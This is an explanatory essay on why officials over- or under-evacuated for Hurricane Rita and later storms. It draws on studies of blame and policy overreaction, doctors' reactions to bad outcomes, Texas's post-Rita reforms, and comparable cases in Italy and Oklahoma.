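The results depend even more on Bf. If nobody minds a false alarm, Bf is zero and any blame for a miss lowers the official's threshold below the public's. With Bm at 350, the threshold for the safely evacuated coast would be 10/550, or less than 2%. Houston's residents proved forgiving, since nearly 70% of those polled after Rita approved of the local response, but officials could not have known that on 21 September. Critics may also blame an official for deaths on the road whether or not the storm comes, which would have the same effect as a higher C.

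An official with a blame cost of 350 already minds disgrace more than the city's entire loss of 200. An official could give disgrace that much weight without noticing, because the city's loss falls mostly on others while the disgrace falls mostly on the official. Most people would deny feeling that way, and many would be right.

### How people assign blame

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, studied blame for failures to prevent terrorism. They first asked 60 students how the Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Of these, 55% wanted it to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, 27% wanted it to concentrate on the likeliest attacks, and only 1% wanted it to concentrate on those that would bring the department the most blame. In principle, people favour something close to the C/L rule.

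Their blame did not follow that principle. McGraw and colleagues asked 111 Princeton students to imagine attacks on bridges, railway stations and skyscrapers, and to rate from 0 to 6 how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent each one. The average was 3.5 for a hijacked airliner and 2.9 for a truck bomb, although the imagined attacks killed equal numbers of people. Later in the session, they rated the truck bomb as more likely, at 4.7 against 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ratings of how likely a type of attack was were almost unrelated to how much they would blame the government for it.

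The next participants were members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom assess probabilities for a living. Of the 323 volunteers, 293 finished the survey. Some first rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, while others first rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then rated how high a priority each attack should have in the budget. On average, priority had a correlation of 0.63 with blame and 0.23 with likelihood, where 1 is a perfect match. The most educated and experienced analysts relied on likelihood no more than the rest.

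A survey of 115 adults suggests that the severity of an attack, rather than a wish to avoid blame, may explain why experts' budget priorities are linked to blame. Budget priority and blame were again correlated, at 0.79. Once McGraw and colleagues allowed for how severe or upsetting each attack would be, or how many people it would kill, the correlation fell below 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. People seem to want protection from the most terrible attacks, and to blame the government most for the same ones. It is reasonable to consider severity, which belongs in the rule as L, but these people largely left out p.

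In the last study, 180 adults rated 12 attacks, and half saw a ranking of how likely the attacks were. The ranking raised the correlation between budget priorities and likelihood from almost nothing to 0.67, but it did not change how much people blamed the government. The groups had only about 18 people each, and the change in priorities just passed a lenient statistical test, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. If the pattern is right, telling people the odds can help a mayor persuade them beforehand but won't work as an excuse afterwards. President Bush had a similar experience after Katrina. Boin, ’t Hart and colleagues (2010), in *Leadership Style, Crisis Response and Blame Management*, judge that his attempts to deflect blame, including the argument that nobody could have foreseen the broken levees, only made things worse.

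McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that they surveyed no policy makers, used imaginary attacks and relied on correlations. Their studies also have a gap that matters for Rita, because they asked people about blame for attacks that the government failed to stop but not for precautions that proved unnecessary. They therefore provide evidence about Bm but none about Bf.

In August 2011, after Hurricane Irene, McGraw said in an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSO that he thought officials could protect themselves by presenting the worst case. He reasoned that people who hear an exaggerated warning are less outraged than people who are told it is safe to stay and then lose their houses. His explanation is plausible, and the forgiving responses in the Houston poll fit it, but it is not an experimental result.

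McGraw and colleagues suggest giving officials who assess risks fixed or lifelong terms, so that they would not lose their jobs over an unlikely disaster. They hope that secure officials would have less reason to exaggerate. Under the threshold formula, if job security removed both blame costs in the table after a publicised miss, officials would evacuate inland areas much less readily, at a threshold of 50% instead of 14%, but the safely cleared coast more readily, at 5% instead of 10%. Elected mayors and county judges can't have such protection. Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey and a chairman of the commission on the September 11 attacks, told NPR that he had found the public very understanding when he explained what he could and could not do, and why. For a hurricane, that would mean publishing the reasons for an evacuation order along with the order.

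### Overreaction on purpose

Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has developed most of the theory of policy overreaction. *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) bases the theory on the well-established psychological finding that many people trust their own intuitions too much, and so explains overreaction as a mistake by leaders.

Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that elected leaders who are vulnerable to voters sometimes overreact or underreact deliberately. In this account, they overreact to please voters or to take credit for an extreme response, and underreact to avoid blame. The underreaction may then lead to a deliberate overreaction. This complicates the usual explanation of Katrina and Rita, in which fear of blame makes officials act too soon. Leaders can also avoid blame by not committing to anything, as the high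 threshold under equal blame shows.

The White House's behaviour fits Maor's sequence fairly well. Boin and colleagues report that when Rita began moving towards the Gulf coast, the White House set out to show that it had learned from Katrina. It briefed reporters in depth on how closely Bush was involved in calling governors and federal officials. This was an effort to repair its reputation after the slow response to Katrina. It may have influenced how many supplies and troops the federal government sent, but the evacuation orders did not come from the federal government.

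Accusations of doing too little can also threaten leaders who have not recently failed. Maor examines that threat during the first wave of the pandemic in *Blame Avoidance, Crisis Exploitation, and COVID-19 Governance Response in Israel*. Maor (2025) addresses self-reinforcing overreactions in *How can Governments Respond to Policy Bubbles Driven by Dysfunctional Emotions*. Theory has developed faster than measurement, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested blame, fresh memory and learning against one another on the same decisions.

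### Doctors after a bad outcome

Medicine offers better data than government because doctors make similar decisions many times and hospitals record them. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues used records from Ontario in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2006). Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Warfarin reduces that risk but can cause serious bleeding, so a doctor can do harm by prescribing or withholding it.

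Choudhry and colleagues studied 530 doctors who had a patient suffer a major bleed while taking warfarin. They compared similar patients each doctor treated in the 90 days before and after the bleed. The odds of prescribing warfarin were 21% lower afterwards, so a doctor who had been giving it to half of such patients would give it to about 44%. The result is only just statistically significant. Prescriptions of another heart drug, unrelated to bleeding, did not change.

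A bleed on warfarin is harm from treatment, whereas a stroke that warfarin might have prevented in an untreated patient is the medical equivalent of a missed warning. Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in prescribing after such strokes, which is evidence against the idea that a miss generally makes professionals act more readily. If anything, these doctors reacted more to harm from treatment than to harm from leaving a patient untreated. By analogy, officials' willingness to evacuate should have fallen more after the deaths on the road to Dallas than it rose after the deaths in New Orleans.

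The timing also fits poorly with the fresh-memory explanation. Prescribing fell more among patients whom the doctors treated longer after the bleed, whereas a vivid memory should have its greatest effect in the first days. A complaint or hospital inquiry weeks later could cause such a delay, but whether that happened can't be determined from prescribing records.

Research on childbirth supports the thesis a little better. In a study published in 2021, the economist Manasvini Singh analysed more than 86,000 deliveries by 231 doctors. AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions* reports that doctors whose last patient had complications in a vaginal delivery were 3.6% more likely to perform a caesarean on the next. After complications in a caesarean, they were 3.4% more likely to choose a vaginal delivery. A doctor who normally performs caesareans in 30 of every 100 deliveries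 would perform them in about 31 of every 100 that immediately follow a vaginal delivery with complications.

Doctors can learn almost nothing about what the next patient needs from one patient's complications, so learning is a poor explanation for the switch. Singh writes in *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions* (The Conversation) that doctors "may overcorrect" after a bad outcome. She told UMass Amherst that switching offers no guaranteed benefit. The records cover 21 years at two teaching hospitals, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small. After complications, doctors were less likely to repeat the approach they had just used, whether that was operating or not operating.

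Both studies concern doctors and their own patients, usually out of public view. White had not made the decisions in New Orleans, but he had watched them fail on television. A public catastrophe may well have a stronger effect than a private one. The medical evidence shows only that a bad outcome can influence skilled people when it should not, that the influence may be slight, and that a miss does not always make them quicker to act.

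### Which explanation fits the officials who handled Rita?

The forecast and the clearance times are enough to explain the surge-zone orders. The three explanations matter for the rest of the response: the appeals for the whole coast to leave at once, the vague invitation to leave for anyone who doubted their roof would hold, the lack of advice to stay home on high ground, and the evacuation orders in inland counties.

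Officials' statements support the learning explanation best. White's full warning about New Orleans was not to follow its example "and think someone's going to get you". Robert Eckels, the Harris County judge, told people not to wait, because "No one will come and get you during the storm", according to HeraldNet. Both men drew a specific and accurate lesson from Katrina, that rescue might not arrive in time. That was a good reason to leave Galveston, but people in brick houses on high ground, who would not need rescuing from a flood, heard the same warnings.

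The decision not to offer shelter in Houston took a lesson of this kind further than the city's geography required. PBS (2005) reported White's explanation that there was no good place for a shelter that could take a direct hit from a Category 5 hurricane, and that nobody should expect a local school to open on Friday. After the misery of the Superdome, few mayors would have wanted a refuge of last resort. But Galveston families who knew nobody on Houston's high ground had to keep driving. White had good reason to worry about the wind, though his reported explanation did not mention the harm a longer journey could do to these families.

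As Dorf thought, officials had left much of C out of their calculations, but probably because they underestimated how many people would leave rather than because of fear. Days after the storm, The Christian Science Monitor reported, White and Eckels both said they now knew that a large number of residents would leave when asked. They had evidently expected fewer, in line with the plans Texas had made before Katrina. Fresh memory may have made the officials' warnings more urgent and less discriminating, but it also affected the public, and officials didn't revise their turnout figures to allow for that. In another HeraldNet report, officials cited images of Katrina to explain the public's behaviour rather than their own.

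No known document or testimony shows that fear of blame influenced any evacuation order for Rita. The closest testimony concerns the return home. In The Texas Tribune's *Timing of Return Can Be as Tricky as Evacuation*, Carl Griffith, the judge of Jefferson County, recalls letting rural residents come back days after landfall. Guy Goodson, the mayor of Beaumont, objected beside the highway while state troopers were still blocking the exits into his city. Griffith remembered that Goodson had "caught a lot of grief", but Goodson said he was worried about public safety, not public pressure. Griffith's account suggests that officials in Texas faced some blame for too much caution that month, at least if they kept people out of their homes.

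Corpus Christi changed its mandatory evacuation to a voluntary one as soon as a direct hit looked unlikely, even though a late turn in the storm's path could have made its leaders look reckless. A strong fear of blame should have prevented that decision, but this is only one city, and its risk had clearly fallen.

The lack of testimony is weak evidence that fear of blame played no part. Few politicians would admit to ordering people onto the roads to save their own careers, and some might not recognise the motive. Officials may also have expected a heavier punishment than they would have received. Boin and colleagues point out that New Orleans re-elected Nagin, while Bush was seen as having failed for the rest of his presidency. Texas officials could not have known in September 2005 that a mayor who waited would keep his job.

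Blame is a more plausible explanation in the care homes, where it would take much less to distort a decision. Suppose moving residents kills an extra 2.6 in every 100, and staying through a hit would kill 10 in 100. Evacuating is then right for the residents only if the chance of a hit is above 26%. A manager would start moving them too soon once the blame for staying through a hit (Bm) was about three times the blame for an unnecessary evacuation (Bf), compared with 19 times for a coast that people can leave safely. A manager who stayed risked charges like those in Louisiana, while one whose residents came back shaken from an unnecessary evacuation could expect some angry families. The blame for staying was probably much more than three times as great, but no manager is on record as having evacuated residents because of the charges.

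Documents from that week could resolve more than another opinion survey. If a draft of White's announcement advised people on high ground to stay home, and someone deleted the sentence because of how it would look after a disaster, that would be the first documented case supporting the blame explanation. If nobody drafted such a sentence, it is more likely that nobody had considered what would happen when those people left.

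## Houston's later choices: Ike in 2008, Harvey in 2017 and plans today

In September 2008, as Hurricane Ike approached, Houston officials told most residents to stay home. White's announcement three years earlier had not included that advice. In 2017, officials ordered no evacuation before Hurricane Harvey, which flooded the city. Both decisions could be sensible corrections of the mistakes made before Rita. But Rita could also have led to an overcorrection in the opposite direction, if the memory of a deadly evacuation kept people home when they should have left.

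### What Texas changed after Rita

Perry, White and Eckels, three of the officials who had urged people to leave, set up a task force in October 2005 to review the evacuation. According to Texas County Progress' *Preventative Measures* (2006), it held public hearings almost every week from late October to mid-December and reported on 14 February 2006. On 21 March Perry signed an executive order to carry out many of its recommendations. The order's text appears in the Federal Highway Administration's *Catastrophic Hurricane Evacuation Plan Evaluation*. A weather-forum post by vbhoutex (2006), *Texas Evacuation Task Force recommendations*, has a longer list of the task force's proposals.

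| What went wrong before Rita | What Texas proposed |
|---|---|
| More than 100 local governments issued their own evacuation orders | One incident commander for each region, with the state controlling traffic when several regions evacuate |
| Many residents could not tell whether they lived in an evacuation zone | Zones by ZIP code, and evacuation information in utility bills |
| Filling stations ran dry and tankers got stuck in traffic | Extra fuel on the routes beforehand, and a state fuel coordinator |
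| Crews opened contraflow about a day late | Written plans for nine stretches of highway, to start before traffic builds up |
| Several care homes had booked the same buses | Local approval of every home's evacuation plan |
| School buses that officials had counted on never came | State coordination with school districts |

The ZIP codes were a simple change and probably the most useful one. Russell Henk, the engineer who proposed them, told the Texas Transportation Institute that the public had not understood the old colour-coded maps, but that everyone knows their ZIP code. A family unsure whether White's order covered it would only have had to look for its ZIP code on a list.

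Planned contraflow would also have helped a great deal in 2005. The task force expected Houston to reverse inbound freeways as early as 60 hours before landfall. For Rita, that would have been about 2:40 p.m. on Wednesday, when the first jams were forming, instead of noon on Thursday.

Fuel is harder to arrange in time. The task force wanted plans to increase fuel supplies 72 hours before an evacuation order. Taken literally, for Rita that would have meant starting on Sunday 18 September, when the storm was still in the Atlantic. Perry's order also left out drinking water, although drivers had spent a day or more in extreme heat.

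Officials who approve every care home's evacuation plan can notice when several homes have hired the same buses. The order also covered unlicensed homes, which Eskovitz found had not been required to have a plan.

The task force's boldest proposal was to let the governor, instead of mayors and county judges, order evacuations. Perry's order did not include it, and local officials still make that decision in 2026.

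Most of the changes made evacuation easier, but few would reduce how many people left. State officials estimated that 3 million people had fled Rita when only 1.3 million needed to, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Texas task force prepares for next hurricane season*. Persuading even half of the other 1.7 million to stay home would have relieved the roads more than any fuel plan. Lawmakers did tell emergency managers to find ways to restore power sooner. Supporters hoped this would encourage people outside the danger areas to stay home, according to the Texas Tribune.

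### Who had to leave for Ike

On Thursday 11 September 2008, Ike was a Category 2 hurricane in the Gulf. Forecasters expected it to strengthen to at least Category 3 and come ashore southwest of Galveston early on Saturday. They had also expected Rita to land southwest of Galveston, so Houston and Galveston were again on the dangerous side of the forecast track. The main difference was that Rita had been a Category 5 at the same stage.

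Harris County ordered people in nine ZIP codes to leave starting at noon on Thursday, according to ABC13, though some reports list eight. Mandatory orders also covered Galveston Island and all or part of several other coastal counties. Ed Emmett, by then the Harris County judge, told everyone else to "shelter in place, or to use the Texas expression, hunker down". The Sun Journal reported that he asked 3 million people to stay, 2 million of them in Houston.

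Emmett added that people who lost power could leave later. This is a good reason to treat wind and surge differently, because a family can drive away from a house without power after the storm, while a surge can trap them during it. White, still the mayor, told NBC Washington that residents were "in a safer, better position if they stay where they are". In 2005 he had told people to leave if they doubted that their home could withstand the wind, but this time he warned them that the wind would be frightening and asked them to stay.

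The Ike evacuation went far better than Rita's. The Houston-Galveston Area Council, a planning body for 13 counties, put the average journey at six to eight hours, compared with 18 to 24 for Rita. Seven of the deaths linked to Ike in Texas happened before landfall, compared with 73 for Rita. More than 1.5 million people evacuated for Ike and more than 3 million for Rita, so there were about 5 of these deaths per million evacuees for Ike and 24 for Rita. Leaving out the bus fire lowers Rita's rate to about 17, still more than three times Ike's.

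The 3 million people whom officials asked to stay did far more to keep the roads clear during Ike than those who ignored orders to leave. The Texas Tribune suggests that the people who ignored the orders helped, but they cannot have helped much. The Los Angeles Times' *Citing faith and fate, some plan to ride out Ike* reports that roughly 90,000 people in three counties refused to leave, equal to about 5% of the 1.5 to 2 million who left.

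Many people still left without an order. On Thursday NBC Washington reported that hundreds of thousands of people were under evacuation orders. If the final number under orders was below a million, at least a third of the evacuees had no mandatory order, though officials had recommended that some of them leave. The advice to stay home therefore probably reduced the shadow evacuation without ending it.

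The advice turned out well for most people inland. The Harris County Flood Control District's *Hurricane Ike 2008* reports that the surge flooded 2,550 homes in the county. At three people per home, that is fewer than 8,000 people, while the mandatory order covered tens of thousands. This suggests the order was large enough, though the total does not show how many of the flooded homes were in the nine ZIP codes. Gusts reached 92 mph at one Houston airport, and some places lost power for weeks.

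The coast fared much worse. The surge destroyed most of the houses on the Bolivar Peninsula, just east of Galveston. Rescuers picked up about 2,000 people by boat and helicopter, in what PBS's *Texas Coast Reels from Hurricane Ike's Destruction* calls the largest search and rescue in the state's history. CBS News' *Officials Seek Lessons From Ike, Gustav* reports 37 deaths in Texas. Another assessment counted 74, probably because it included more indirect deaths. The Texas Observer's *Letter From Galveston* gives an early count of six deaths in Galveston County, including three people whose health reportedly failed after they lost electricity.

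For Ike, Galveston's order to evacuate the whole island took effect about 38 hours before landfall, compared with almost 57 for Rita. The city's mayor explained in The Austin Chronicle's *Q&A* (2009) that Galveston evacuates in stages, beginning with a voluntary call for the West End, which the seawall does not protect. Buddy Benton, who spent the storm in a Galveston high school, told EMS1 that the mayor should have ordered everyone out at least two days ahead.

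Galveston's city manager, Steve LeBlanc, said in HeraldNet's *Many regret ignoring orders to evacuate from Ike* that residents had enough time to leave. Journeys took six to eight hours, so he was right about anyone with a car. Water was coming over the seawall by Friday afternoon, about 28 hours after the order took effect. In 2005 the surge zones took roughly 35 hours to clear, so the same order in Rita's traffic could have left people on the road as the water rose. Galveston had most of an extra day to decide because Houston's residents stayed off the highways.

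### Did memories of Rita keep people on the coast?

Estimates of the share of Galveston's residents who ignored the evacuation order for Ike range from a quarter to 40%. Only 10 to 15% of the county's residents had stayed for Rita. The Texas Tribune attributes many of the refusals to memories of Rita and cites Eric Pallares, who took 25 hours to reach Dallas with his newborn son in 2005. He returned to find a few trees down, and he stayed home for Ike. But Pallares lived in Houston, where officials were asking most people to stay, so he may have been following their advice.

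The share of people who stayed for Ike was also fairly ordinary. According to *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a study of Galveston residents after Ike, 30 to 40% of people in official evacuation zones do not leave in most regions. Rita, a Category 5 storm in the Gulf only three weeks after Katrina, was the exception. Compliance could have fallen back to normal by 2008 even if the roads had been clear in 2005.

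The interviews in that study are the best direct evidence that Rita influenced decisions during Ike. The researchers paired people who had left with people from the same neighbourhood who had stayed, so that their incomes and storm damage would be comparable. Those who stayed rated the threat from Ike as low compared with getting caught in traffic. That was a reasonable concern for someone who had spent a day on Interstate 45 in 2005, though it assumed a repeat of jams that officials were trying to prevent.

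Ike's category gave people another reason to stay. After Rita, Zhang and colleagues found that most of the coastal residents they interviewed would leave for a Category 3 hurricane but stay for a Category 2. Ike came ashore as a Category 2, but it was so large that it pushed a surge of 10 to 20 feet onto parts of the coast.

Bill Read, the director of the National Hurricane Center, acknowledged in the Picayune Item's *More communication, education needed in hurricanes* (2009) that the centre had not communicated this danger well. Thirty-six hours before Ike struck, the centre estimated a 50 to 60% chance of more than 10 feet of water at Galveston, but it did not show the estimate in a graphic. Many residents would have seen Ike's low category without seeing how likely the flood was.

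Rebecca Morss and Mary Hayden, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, interviewed 49 coastal residents about five weeks after Ike. The amount of flooding surprised many residents, including longtime ones, according to their paper *Storm surge and "certain death"*. The local weather office had warned that people in some areas faced "certain death" if they stayed. About 20% of those interviewed said this warning had helped persuade them to leave, and close to 30% had never heard it, according to UCAR's *We only talked to survivors* (2011). The interviews could not include anyone who had stayed and drowned.

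Most of the Rita evacuees Morss interviewed said they would leave again. But she told Live Science, in *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*, that people's minds change after a couple of years, as memories of disasters like Katrina fade. If so, fading memories of Katrina, rather than memories of the Rita traffic, may explain why compliance dropped.

A better test would compare coastal residents who spent a day on the road in 2005 with neighbours who got away quickly. If the traffic in 2005 kept people at home for Ike, the first group should have been more likely to stay. The existing evidence suggests that memories of Rita were one of several reasons why people stayed, and probably not the main one.

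### Harvey and the decision not to evacuate

Harvey came ashore northeast of Corpus Christi on Friday 25 August 2017 as a Category 4 hurricane, then slowed and dropped more than 50 inches of rain on parts of the Houston area. On the day of landfall, Governor Greg Abbott told people in Houston and Corpus Christi to "strongly consider evacuating", but Houston and Harris County officials told residents to stay put. The Texas Tribune (2017) reports that the storm flooded thousands of homes and killed more than 80 people. Diane Alston, whose neighbours in League City had to be rescued, said her family would probably have left if they had known how bad it would be.

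Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, argued that putting 2.3 million people on the road would be dangerous. In the Miami Herald's *Houston's last hurricane evacuation?* he used a figure of 6.5 million and said an evacuation order would create "a nightmare". Emmett, still the county judge, called the idea of evacuating 2 million people outrageous.

Rita's toll gives a rough idea of the danger they had in mind. Ninety deaths among 2.5 to 3.7 million evacuees is 24 to 36 per million. At that rate, evacuating 2.3 million people would kill about 55 to 85, and evacuating 6.5 million about 155 to 235. Some of the people who died in Harvey lived outside Houston, so evacuating the city could not have saved everyone. On these figures, an evacuation might well have killed more people than it saved.

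An evacuation of all of Houston would probably have gone more like Rita's than Ike's. At Ike's rate of about 5 deaths per million, moving 2.3 million people would kill about 11, but the roads worked well for Ike largely because most of Houston stayed at home. Water on the roads would probably have added to the danger. Marshall Shepherd, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Georgia, pointed out that drivers accounted for 66% of American flood deaths in 2014.

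Emmett also had an argument that did not depend on Rita. Planners know which land a storm surge can reach, and therefore whom to evacuate, but they cannot tell days ahead where the heaviest rain will fall. Suppose 5% of the homes in a county will flood, but nobody can tell which. An order to evacuate the whole county then sends 19 households onto the roads unnecessarily for every household it gets out of a flooded home. The threshold rule should use each household's 5% chance of flooding, even if a flood somewhere in the county is almost certain.

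These are strong arguments against emptying the city, but weaker ones against moving people out of the places most likely to flood. On the Friday, Russel Honoré, a retired general who had led the military response to Katrina, told people to leave if their area had flooded before. Emmett argued that officials do not normally evacuate people for rain, noting that the county had had three major rain events in the previous two years. But those storms had also shown which neighbourhoods flood.

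If Houston had asked 200,000 people in those neighbourhoods to leave, the evacuation would have killed about five to seven of them even at Rita's death rate, and a short drive to higher ground within the city should be much safer than a day on the interstate. The order would have been worthwhile if it prevented more than a handful of drownings. However, it would have missed many of the homes that Harvey flooded, because the storm was worse than the earlier ones. Officials would also have needed to open shelters before the rain began.

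Turner talked about evacuating 2.3 or 6.5 million people, which made the choice sound like all or nothing. This is the best evidence that Rita distorted a later decision, but it is limited. He gave these explanations in public when the city was already flooding, and officials may have privately considered a smaller evacuation and rejected it for good reasons.

Corpus Christi, which is on the coast and was much closer than Houston to Harvey's landfall, called only a voluntary evacuation. The hurricane came ashore farther along the coast, and the city escaped serious damage. But storm surge was a danger there, and city leaders could not have counted on the hurricane missing them. If any Texas officials were too reluctant to order people out before Harvey, it was more likely those in Corpus Christi than those in Houston.

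### Plans in 2026

Jesse Ryholt, the emergency management coordinator for Galveston County, told Public Health Watch in 2026 that "it would really, really take a lot" for the county to order a mass evacuation. This reluctance could be a lesson from Rita, or it may predate the traffic jam, since the county judge in 2005, Jim Yarbrough, did not order a county-wide evacuation for Rita. Cities in the county usually make their own decisions first, so the threshold for evacuating the island can be much lower than the threshold for evacuating the whole county.

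Brian Murray, Harris County's deputy emergency management coordinator, said that most hurricane plans assume 120 hours between a storm's arrival in the Gulf and its landfall. Because storms now sometimes strengthen very quickly, the county is working out how to complete the same preparations in 60 hours. Under the task force's proposals, Houston might need to reverse freeway lanes 60 hours before landfall. On the shorter timeline, officials would have to do this as soon as they began planning, or start later and accept longer traffic queues.

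The roads have not kept up with the population either. Between 2005 and 2014, the population of a 40-county area of southeast Texas and the Gulf coast grew by 20%, while highway lane miles grew by 5%. In the earlier example of a single road out of Houston, the last driver waited almost 25 hours. With 20% more vehicles and 5% more capacity, that driver would wait more than 31 hours. Opening contraflow from the start would cut the wait to about four hours at best, which is why the 60-hour limit matters.

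John Barton, a former deputy director of the state transport department, told The Texas Tribune in 2015 that he was not seriously concerned about a repeat of Rita's congestion. He cited better contraflow plans, road sensors, and wider shoulders that can carry traffic in an emergency. Nim Kidd, the state's emergency management chief, thought the congestion could happen again if people did not heed the warnings.

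Officials now have much better estimates than they had in 2005. Texas A&M Stories' *Research collaboration helps Gulf Coast communities plan for the unpredictable* (2026) describes how researchers and emergency managers in southeast Texas worked out clearance times for 88 scenarios. Local officials can look up the results in HURREVAC, the main software they use to time evacuations. The researchers are also studying how residents respond to warnings, which planners had badly misjudged before Rita.

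People who need help to leave can join a state register, and Galveston County plans to take them by bus to a hub in Texas City, where other buses will carry them inland. The register is voluntary, so some of the people who most need a bus may not be on it. The region's planners revise the ZIP-code map every year. Francis Rodriguez, who coordinates incident management for the Houston-Galveston Area Council, said nobody really knows how the maps and routes will work in a mass evacuation, because there has not been one since they were updated. The evacuation for Ike was large and used an early version of the ZIP-code plan, but most of Houston stayed home.

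### Overcorrection in reverse, or better targeting?

Officials did not overcorrect for the harm done by the Rita evacuation by responding to Ike less strongly than the forecast justified. They still ordered people in the surge zones to leave, and they told people inland, who were in much less danger, to stay. Houston's mayor, who held office during both storms, had blurred that distinction before Rita in 2005.

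Given what officials knew during Harvey, they were right to keep most of Houston at home, and would have been even if Rita had never happened. Their failure to ask people in known flood areas to leave is harder to defend, and Rita may have contributed by making any evacuation order sound like an order to empty the city. Some coastal residents who should have left before Ike probably stayed because they remembered Rita's traffic. Rita seems mostly to have led officials to target evacuations better, but also to have made both officials and residents somewhat too reluctant to evacuate.

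Houston did not face the same choice during Ike or Harvey as it had in 2005. White and Emmett persuaded most of Houston to stay home for Ike, a Category 2 storm. If another Category 5 headed for the coast southwest of Galveston, officials would have to evacuate the surge zones immediately while asking millions of other people to stay home through stronger winds than Ike's.

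## What other places did after a missed warning

Houston has faced only one major hurricane threat within weeks of a neighbour's disaster, so its history cannot show whether the response to Rita was typical. Officials and residents in Italy, Oklahoma, California and England have also had to decide how strongly to react to a new danger soon after a deadly failure or a frightening disaster. Some had seen people punished for the earlier deaths, while others only remembered what had happened.

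### Garfagnana after the L'Aquila trial

In April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila. In October 2012 a court convicted seven members of the national High Risk Commission, six of them scientists, of manslaughter. The court faulted them for failing to communicate the danger properly rather than for failing to predict the earthquake, which nobody can do. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014.

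Three months after the convictions, people in Garfagnana, a hilly part of Tuscany, had been feeling tremors for a week. According to a timeline by barganews (2013), a local news site, the Civil Protection Department told the mayor of Castelnuovo di Garfagnana at 9 p.m. on 31 January that strong tremors were possible. At 10:19 p.m. the mayor advised residents on Twitter to "sleep away from home", and then decided to evacuate the historic centre. Twenty minutes later the mayor of Barga invited people in tall or vulnerable buildings to leave.

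Thousands of people were advised to spend the night in cars or schools, and hospitals and care homes moved everyone out, according to the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013). No earthquake came, and people went home in the morning. The Civil Protection Department then stressed in a statement that it was the mayors who had decided to evacuate.

The head of the department, Franco Gabrielli, called the alarm "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who estimated a risk at between zero and 40% would now report 40% to protect themselves. Nobody has spoken as directly about how blame affected the warnings before Rita. But Maffini was describing other people's motives, and her department had just passed responsibility for the evacuation to the mayors.

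Stefano Gresta, the president of Italy's geophysics institute, agreed that the convictions had had a big impact, but described a different one. Scientists now kept strictly to their results and interpretations, and he thought something had gone wrong as their assessment passed between levels of government. In the past, the commission and the councils had filtered such assessments before the public heard them. After the trial, anyone who held a warning back risked prosecution. Fear of blame could therefore have lowered the threshold for raising an alarm even if no one exaggerated, because each official would find it safer to pass a warning on than to judge how likely the earthquake was.

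An alarm like this might have happened even without the trial. The BBC reported that people in Garfagnana had never panicked this way before, but Blitz Quotidiano (2013), an Italian news site, describes a very similar night on 23 January 1985. Seismologists warned on the television news that strong shocks were possible, residents left their homes, and no earthquake followed. Critics then accused the civil protection authorities of causing a false alarm. Blitz Quotidiano argued that by 2013 officials would find that accusation much easier to face than a conviction for failing to warn. Only the blame for missing an earthquake had grown since 1985. An earthquake in the Emilia region in 2012 had also given Italians a more recent reason to be afraid.

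For most families, leaving home for the night was a small enough burden to make sense even if a strong earthquake was very unlikely. If staying indoors through one is 200 times as bad as spending a night in the car, leaving is worthwhile once the probability exceeds 0.5%. Anne Thornley-Bennett, who took her children out of their house in Barga, told the BBC that "if anything did happen, you'd never forgive yourself". Council staff brought out plastic chairs at 2 a.m., and she said that people had not really minded. Moving hospital patients and care-home residents at night was much riskier, although the BBC mentions no injuries. The mayor of Barga's advice to people in vulnerable buildings was a better use of the warning than a general call to sleep elsewhere.

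### Oklahoma City after the Moore tornado

On 20 May 2013 a tornado killed 24 people in and around Moore, a suburb of Oklahoma City. According to KGOU (2014), a public radio station in Oklahoma, 97% of the people in its path had more than half an hour's warning. The events 11 days later were therefore not strictly an overcorrection, but they are a useful test of how people react to a recent disaster when no warning was missed.

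At about 6 p.m. on Friday 31 May, another tornado formed near El Reno, west of the city. It grew to 4.2 kilometres across, the widest on record, and moved towards Oklahoma City during the rush hour. The usual official advice is to shelter in an inside room on the lowest floor. Some broadcasters instead told people who could not get below ground to drive south at once. Traffic jammed the highways as far as Norman, south of the city, where some drivers abandoned their cars and ran into the National Weather Center.

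The tornado died out at 6:45 p.m., before it reached the densely populated part of the city. It killed eight people, all in vehicles, including three experienced storm chasers. Hatzis and Klockow-McClain report in *A Spatiotemporal Perspective on the 31 May 2013 Tornado Evacuation* that none of the people fleeing the city died, but this was largely luck. They cite an estimate that a tornado of the same size could have killed 225 drivers if it had crossed the jammed roads, assuming that half of those in its most violent part would die. Even when the strongest tornadoes destroy a permanent house, only 1 to 2% of the people inside die, while a violent tornado has an 18 to 31% chance of lifting a car off the ground. Most people who drove away were therefore leaving a safer place for a more dangerous one.

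The National Weather Service's *May 2013 Oklahoma Tornadoes and Flash Flooding* (2014) compares the flight from Oklahoma City with the evacuation for Rita. Many residents, and even some emergency managers, told its interviewers that fear left by the storms of 19 and 20 May had led people to follow advice to drive away rather than keep to their own shelter plans. Broadcasters had given similar advice before other very large tornadoes.

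Strong language can have this effect without a recent disaster. The assessment cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in tornado-prone regions, in which 7% said they would drive away after a "moderate" to "severe" warning and 18.3% said they would if the warning described the tornado as "incredible". People don't always do what they tell researchers, but the wording alone increased how many said they would leave.

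Traffic records give a better idea of how much the memory of Moore mattered. Hatzis and Klockow-McClain searched hourly counts from six metropolitan areas between 2011 and 2018 for days when, during a tornado warning, the main direction of traffic swung from one extreme to the other within three hours. On 31 May 2013 this happened at 14 of the 33 counting stations around Oklahoma City. Only two other days reached the study's cut-off of one station in five, both in Oklahoma City: 24 May 2011, two days after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, and 19 May 2013.

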